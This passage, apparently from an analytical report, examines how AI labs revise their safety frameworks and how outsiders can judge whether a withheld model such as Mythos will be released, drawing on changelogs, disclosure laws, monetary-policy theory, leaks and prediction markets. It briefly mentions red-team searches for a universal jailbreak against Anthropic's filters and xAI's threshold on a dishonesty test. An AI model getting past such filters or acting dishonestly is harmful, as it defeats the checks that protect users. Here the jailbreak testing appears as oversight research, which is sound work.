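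Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0 it dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates", though it announced that it had sharpened its definitions. Without a figure, outsiders will find it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.1 was an improvement by Zhu's measures, because DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened and the strict rate was the lowest in the study.

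Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. It described the change as "adjusting the update cadence", so readers couldn't tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent. Its changelog listed only six items for 21 material changes. Companies that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned. The length of a company's account of its changes made less difference, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of either pattern.

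The silent revision rate is undefined for xAI because the company explained nothing, so a ranking of companies by this rate would omit the least open one. Until June 2026, xAI's policy was to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The company then replaced that threshold with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable.

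The rate also gives every change the same weight. Meta's framework used to prescribe "Do not release" for a model that reached its high-risk threshold. In 2026 Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" and said so plainly in its changelog. That change probably matters more than dozens of silent ones to anyone relying on Meta to withhold a dangerous model.

### Why a justification is not enough

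California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define a material modification. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the catastrophic risks of internal use, so the duty to publish and justify changes applies to some promises about models a lab is withholding.

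The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains the European duties. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, they must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies don't have to sign, because they can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules.

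A company can satisfy either duty with a general account, like those that left a third of the changes in Zhu's study only partly announced. The invented lab could justify its new partner limits by saying that hospitals need to repair their software. Even if this justification were honest and convincing, readers would not learn that the limit had risen from 60 to 600. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they give no sign that the duty has made revisions clearer.

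A redline, a full marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, would show the 600. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its policy, though not for version 3.0. Zhu does not count any change in a redlined revision as silent, because the reader can see every edit, and tested this on the April 2026 revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic described two clarifications, which it said did not significantly change the policy's substance, and some smaller edits. Zhu found five material changes, four of them weakenings, and the redline showed them all. One of the five affected which internal models Anthropic must cover in its risk reports, and neither of the company's written summaries mentioned it.

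Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter. The one for version 3.1 marks 15 passages, and six of these are only editorial. Zhu therefore proposes that companies should have to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A company could leave an awkward change off such a list, so outsiders are better served by a list and a redline together. The invented lab could add this to its annex:

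17. *Revisions.* The company keeps every version of this text online with its date and hash. At least 30 days before a new version takes effect, it publishes a redline and a list of every changed clause, with the direction of each change and the reason. A change missing from the list has no effect.

The last sentence removes the benefit of a silent change, since the old clause would remain in force.

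### Whether companies kept their White House commitments

A company can break a promise without rewriting it, so an auditor also has to check what the company does. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored every company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

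The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The other ten ranged from 53% for IBM to 13% for Apple. A low score shows that a company published little evidence of keeping its commitments, but it may still have kept them. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either.

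The low scores for protecting model weights matter most here, because that commitment is the closest to a promise to withhold a model. The study gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the higher figure can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero, and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 21%. On another indicator, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

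The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and their wording was often too vague to test. For example, one commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as empowering them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done to meet it and what they would have done without it.

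Later checks have mostly covered what companies write. Seven of the twelve companies scored by Stelling and colleagues earned no points for internal audit, which means that many had not even committed to checking themselves. Anthropic promises in its policy to have an outside party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

Anthropic has also reported some of its own lapses. When it revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal. In the same revision, it openly extended the interval to six months, for the plausible reason that the shorter one led to rushed testing. An auditor who had saved only the new version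 would have concluded that the tests were on time.

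## Reading a lab's conduct and market prices for signs of release

A lab can prepare to release a model without changing the wording of its promise to withhold it. Outsiders then have to judge from the lab's conduct, such as new partners, new prices or a model name that appears in a product. How much they can see depends partly on what the lab promised.

### Promising something visible

Central banks face a similar choice in how to hold down inflation. *The Advantage of Transparent Instruments of Monetary Policy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2001) compares a bank that fixes its exchange rate with one that limits the growth of the money supply. In Stokey's version of the model, a fixed exchange rate passes foreign inflation on to the home country. Under a money target, inflation equals money growth plus a random shock from how quickly people spend their money. Stokey calls an instrument "tight" if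 it determines inflation closely, and "observable" if the public can see how the bank used it.

Anyone can look up an exchange rate, but in the model people can't see money growth and have to infer it from inflation. If the central bank promises zero money growth and inflation comes out at 3%, they don't know whether the bank cheated or had bad luck. If they always forgave high inflation, the bank would cheat, so they have to stop trusting it whenever inflation passes some limit, even if this sometimes punishes an honest bank.

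A bank that can't bind itself may prefer the peg even if inflation then varies more, whereas one that could bind itself would choose the instrument that controls inflation more tightly. In one set of values that Stokey uses, the shock under a money target has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Her formulas imply that the peg is still better if its own shock has a standard deviation of up to about 1.2 points. Raising the noise under the money target from 0.8 to 1.4 points nearly doubles the chance of an undeserved loss of trust, from about 1 in 2,100 periods to 1 in 1,100. These chances are small, but in this version of the model the public never trusts the bank again after such a loss, an outcome that Stokey says "strains the imagination".

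A promise that "nobody will use M1 to attack computers" targets something very close to the harm, but outsiders can't observe whether the lab keeps it. If the lab instead promises that only organisations on a published list can use M1, it also blocks plenty of harmless use, but a journalist can check by trying to buy access. A lab that relies on its reputation should build its promise around the list. The limit on internal use is more like the money target, because without an auditor, rivals could only guess at internal use from how fast the lab's next models improve, and a lucky month of research would look like a breach.

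Kehoe and Atkeson (2006) argue in *The Advantage of Transparency in Monetary Policy Instruments* that, as a general rule, tightness is always desirable, while transparency is desirable when a government can't commit. A lab that has put its keys in escrow can therefore make some promises that are harder for outsiders to check, because it can't easily break them even when nobody is looking.

Sometimes one instrument has both qualities. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007), in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*, favour interest rates over both older candidates because a central bank can link them tightly to its goal and the public can see them more easily than money growth. The hacking test in the promise about M1 comes closest to having both qualities, because it measures the dangerous ability itself and an outsider can run it on any model the lab sells.

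### When an honest mistake looks like cheating

Even a visible action can be ambiguous if the reason for it is private. In *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, Canzoneri (1984) describes a familiar dispute in which the money supply grows faster than the Federal Reserve had planned. The Federal Reserve explains that people want to hold more money and that it is supplying the extra to keep prices stable. Critics reply that it is inflating the economy to raise employment. Canzoneri points out that outsiders cannot settle the argument because the Federal Reserve's forecast of the demand for money is private information.

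Anthropic's statements in the week before it released Fable 5 left outsiders with the same problem. On 2 June 2026 the company said it still lacked the necessary safeguards, and a week later it said it had them. Its engineers may have finished the safeguards in between, the first statement may have been out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company may have lowered its standard. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outsiders had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the filters on almost any request. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. This is useful evidence about the filters, but it doesn't show when Anthropic knew they were ready, because 25 people could do 1,000 hours of testing in a working week.

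A lab can reduce this suspicion by publishing its private forecast before acting on it. If Anthropic had published in April how many successful attacks on its filters it would tolerate, and then reported the actual count every two weeks, outsiders could have compared the June decision with those figures. Even if a lab was wrong about the date, outsiders could see its reason for changing it.

### What outsiders could see before Fable 5

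Some of the signs before the June release came from Anthropic's own announcements, while others appeared by accident.

| Date in 2026 | What outsiders could see | Announcement or leak |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Unpublished information about Mythos | Leak; Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model |
| 7 April | Twelve named launch partners, one of them Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations | Announcement |
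| 22 May | A general release "in the near future", once far stronger safeguards exist | Announcement |
| 23 May | The name "Mythos 1" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Leak |
| 25–26 May | A "Claude Mythos Preview" option in Claude Code, soon removed | Leak |
| 28 May | Mythos-class models for all customers "in the coming weeks" | Announcement |
| 2 June | About 150 new partners, for a total of about 200 | Announcement |
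| 9 June | The release of Fable 5 | Announcement |

Fortune (2026) reported that the March leak apparently resulted from human error. The leak established that the model existed but gave little idea of whether the public would ever get it. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it would test new safeguards on a forthcoming, less risky Opus model, which gave outsiders something specific to watch for.

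Anthropic's tone changed in its progress report of 22 May, where the company looked forward to a general release but also said that no developer, itself included, had strong enough safeguards yet. The next day, TestingCatalog (2026), a site that looks for unreleased features in AI products, called this a notable shift. The clearest signal came on 28 May, when Anthropic wrote near the end of its launch post for a different model, Opus 4.8, that it expected to bring Mythos-class models to everyone within weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported this the same day, so outsiders didn't need leaks to learn that a release was near.

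The leaks were weaker evidence. *Anthropic's 'Mythos 1' Keeps Appearing Despite Restricted Access Claims* reports that users briefly saw the label "claude-mythos-1-preview" in Claude Code, and that there had been similar sightings before. Tech Jacks Solutions traced the sighting of 25 and 26 May to a developer's personal blog, and cautioned that a tool can be ready for a model before the company has decided to deploy it. Anthropic may also have been preparing the option for partners who already had access. The name was misleading too, because the model the public received in June was called Fable 5.

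The larger partner list was also an ambiguous sign. A lab might add partners as a step towards general release, or because it intends to keep the model restricted and wants more defenders to benefit. On 2 June, Anthropic presented the expansion as something to do "in the meantime", while it worked on safeguards. Which explanation was better remained unclear until the release a week later.

Other news gave outsiders reason to raise their estimate of G, the lab's temptation to release. Insurance Journal's longer version of the Bloomberg story reported that Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation above $900 billion. 9to5Mac pointed out that the company had announced its plans for a stock market listing the day before it expanded the partner programme. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, so the advantage of selling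 first would not last.

### What traders expected

Economists can use bond prices to judge whether people believe a promise of low inflation. Many governments sell both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation. If the ordinary kind yields 4% and the inflation-linked kind 1.5%, investors expect inflation of very roughly 2.5%, though the gap also reflects how they feel about risk and how easily they can sell each bond.

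Prediction markets provide a similar measure for a model release. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens by a certain date and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 21 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 21%. If the event is a breach of a promise, subtracting the price from $1 gives an estimate of the promise's credibility.

The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi both offered contracts on a public release of Mythos. The May prices below come from Papermarket's and Polymarket's pages, both titled *Claude Mythos released by…?*. Kalshi's June prices come from ClearMarket and Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, and the last June price comes from Struct, which records trades on Polymarket.

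| Date in 2026 | Market | Deadline for the release | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Polymarket | 30 June | 21 cents |
| 14 May | Polymarket | 30 June | 11 cents |
| 3 June | Kalshi | Before 1 July | 21 cents |
| 3 June | Kalshi | Before 1 August | 68 cents |
| 3 June | Kalshi | Before 1 September | 80 cents |
| 8 June | Kalshi | Before 1 October | 87 cents |
| 9 June, after the launch | Polymarket | 9 June | 99.9 cents |

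By 2 May traders had exchanged about $353,000 on Polymarket's various deadlines, but only $78,000 of this was on the 30 June contract. Much of the rest was probably on earlier deadlines, such as 30 April, which had passed without a release. Over the next twelve days the price of the 30 June contract fell from 21 to about 11 cents. If a release had been equally likely on every remaining day, the price would have fallen to about 17 cents just because fewer days were left. The other six cents reflect a change of opinion or a few impatient sellers, who could have moved the price because only about $12,400 of that contract was traded in the whole period.

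Kalshi's prices on 3 June are more surprising. Anthropic had said six days earlier that a release was weeks away, and the release came six days later, yet traders gave only a 21% chance of one in June. Any doubt that Anthropic would use the name "Mythos", which Kalshi's contract required, can't explain much of this, because the same traders put an 87% chance on a public model of that name before December. If the choice of name had nothing to do with the date, they saw at most a 24% chance (0.21/0.87) of a June release under any name. They may have expected a longer wait because Anthropic said on 2 June that the safeguards didn't exist yet.

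### One release and two settlements

When Fable 5 appeared on 9 June, people who had bet on a public release of Mythos won on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi. Polymarket's mid-May rules required the model to be named "Claude Mythos" or confirmed as the one in the March leak, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*. The rules for its 9 June contract also accepted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". Anthropic used that term for Fable 5 in the first sentence of its announcement, and the contract paid out, as Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* records. Under the May rules, traders would have had to argue over whether Fable 5 was the leaked model.

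Kalshi's contracts would settle as "Yes" only if a model "called Mythos" was released to the public, not just in a closed beta. Anthropic released two models on the same day, but Fable 5 was public and not called Mythos, and Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. The contracts for 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September therefore all settled as "No" (Hari, 2026, *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*). Traders had exchanged about 400,000 contracts for each of the first two dates.

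The two markets differed in the same way as the people who argued over Anthropic's April statement. Kalshi's rule was based on the named model, while Polymarket's later rule was based on the level of ability. A still later Polymarket contract described Fable 5 as "also known as" Claude Mythos, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*. Kalshi opened a second set of contracts that counted models branded Fable. Those paid out on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, while the original contracts stayed open because Mythos 5.1 was still restricted.

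Kalshi's contract for a public Mythos before 1 October fell from 87 cents on 8 June to 1 cent on 1 September. Between those dates, Anthropic released that level of ability, and traders learned that the company would sell it under another name. Someone who watched only the price could have wrongly concluded that traders had become much more confident that Anthropic would hold back.

Hari treats Kalshi's year-end contract as two questions. He supposes an 85% chance that Anthropic would ship another model of this class by then, and a one in four chance that the public version would be called Mythos. Multiplying them gives 21%, close to the market price. To judge a lab's restraint from such a price, outsiders first have to divide it by their estimate of the chance that a released model would carry the name in the contract.

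### How much a thin market can tell

The market for bets on Mythos was tiny compared with the market for government bonds. By 13 May it had drawn 1,282 traders and $299,000 of trading, an average of about $230 each, according to Polymarket Explorer. The 9 June contract later reached about $1 million, from 1,165 traders. Part of that came from people buying at 99.9 cents, when the outcome was almost certain. Buying 5,000 contracts at that price adds about $5,000 to the volume but provides almost no new information. A contract on a release on exactly 26 June attracted only 36 traders and $971, according to Struct.

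A small order can also move the price. Value the Markets' *Impact of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release on Market Predictions* reports that in a similar market, on the release of Claude Opus 4.7, a $258 trade was enough to shift the odds by five percentage points, and a single large order probably caused a jump from 55% to 70%. On 1 September the last trade in Kalshi's year-end Mythos market was for only 38 contracts, at 25 cents, and the price had swung between 13 and 39 cents within an hour. Buyers were offering 15 cents and sellers were asking 24, so Hari treats the odds as a range of 15% to 24%.

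If people started using these prices to judge a lab's promise, the lab would have a reason to influence the prices. At $258 for every five points, pushing the odds of a breach from 40% down to 10% would cost about $1,500, a trivial sum for a lab that could gain $1.8 billion from a release. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but only if they noticed and were confident enough to bet against someone who might know more. Kalshi prohibits trading on inside information. Its rules, as shown on Solflare, also ban trading by employees of the organisation that verifies the outcome, but they name that organisation as OpenAI, presumably by mistake.

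A market on the promise about M1 could avoid some of these problems. It would need two contracts, one on any general release before 1 September 2027 and one on a breach, with the second settled by the arbitrator's published ruling. If the first trades at 30 cents and the second at 10, traders see a 10% chance that the lab will break its promise and a 20% chance that it will release the model early for a permitted reason. A foundation could pay a firm to always offer to buy and sell, so that small orders would move the price less. The lab, its staff, the panel and the certifier should not trade in the market.

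### Combining the signals

Where no market exists, or too few people trade in it, outsiders can estimate the chance of a release themselves with Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability. They need a starting estimate and, for each signal, how often it appears before a release and how often it appears when no release follows.

Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the invented lab will release M1 within 90 days. The lab then adds many new partners, which they believe labs do in 80% of the 90-day periods that end in a release and 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such periods, 100 would end in a release, and labs would add many partners in 80 of those. Labs would also add many partners in 270 of the 900 periods that don't end in a release. That makes 350 periods in which labs add many partners, and 80 of them end in a release, so their estimate rises to 23%.

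Next, users spot M1's name in one of the lab's public products. The outsiders expect such a leak in half of the periods that end in a release and in 5% of the others. A leak would therefore occur in 40 of the 80 periods with an expansion and a release, and in 13.5 of the 270 with an expansion but no release. The chance of a release is now 40/53.5, or about 75%.

The leak influenced the outsiders most because they assumed that false alarms are rare, and that assumption is fragile. On 4 February 2026, *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch* (Çıtak, 2026) described a leaked label containing the date 3 February. Claude Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, according to Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?*, almost five months later and well outside a 90-day window. Valletta Software adds that companies have withdrawn models from early listings and never shipped them.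 People tend to forget those cases more readily than a leak that came just before a launch.

The calculation also treats the leak as independent of the expansion. But a lab that adds 150 partners has to build a way for them to access the model, and the model's name may accidentally appear in a public product during that work. If leaks therefore occur in 20% of the periods with an expansion and no release, the outsiders' final estimate of the chance of a release falls from 75% to 43%.

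A second leak deserves even more caution. The sightings of 23 May and 25–26 May 2026 may well have had the same cause, Anthropic's work on one version of Claude Code. An observer who treated the second sighting as independent evidence of the same strength would raise the probability of a release from 75% to 97%. If a second sighting follows the first 90% of the time before a release and 80% of the time otherwise, the probability should rise only to 77%. Likewise, ten articles about Anthropic's sentence of 28 May contain no more evidence than the sentence itself. Updating a market price for a leak that traders had already seen would also count the same evidence twice.

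### Signals that cost something to fake

A lab that knows outsiders are watching can remove a stray label from its products or announce new partners in smaller groups, so outsiders should give more weight to signs that are hard for the lab to produce or hide. Five such signs are worth following, in addition to changes in the text of the lab's framework.

Lobbying is the easiest sign to fake. A lab can ask for strict rules while it prepares a launch, and doing so takes only a few meetings. Talks with officials are also ambiguous. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with the US government, but a responsible lab would do that whether it meant to release the model or keep it restricted.

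Results from an unreleased model are harder to invent if outsiders can check them. By 22 May, six security firms and Anthropic had examined 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview reported in freely available software, and about 91% of them were real. Such results are good evidence of what a model can do, but the lab chooses when to publish them and may only want the attention. They can also mislead outsiders about when a release will come. Anthropic estimated in the same update that it had told developers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been fixed. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, relying on its filters instead of waiting for the repairs, so an outsider who expected it to wait would have predicted too long a delay.

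Several resignations within a few weeks from the team that tests a withheld model should worry outsiders, because a lab can't easily stage the departure of its safety staff, and people who resign may give up valuable shares. One or two resignations mean little, because people also leave for better jobs. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show how hard it can be to establish why someone left.

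Faking a price costs a lab money, because it has to serve customers at the price it publishes. After their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times the price of Opus 4.8. A price that high suits a small group with urgent work. A sharp cut would suggest that the lab wants many more users, or that the model has become cheaper to run. But Anthropic cut the price by more than half only on the day it released Fable 5, so a price cut can come too late to warn of a release.

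Serving capacity is the hardest sign to fake, because a general release takes far more chips than a partner programme and the lab has to pay for them. But a lab can still release a model when it is short of chips. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without being sure it could meet demand. It included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. New chips are also an unreliable sign by themselves, since a lab can use them for training or other products. The independent host named in the annex for M1 would see a clearer sign if the lab asked it for ten times as many servers. The lab must then expect far more use than the promise allows, and the host can tell the panel the same day.
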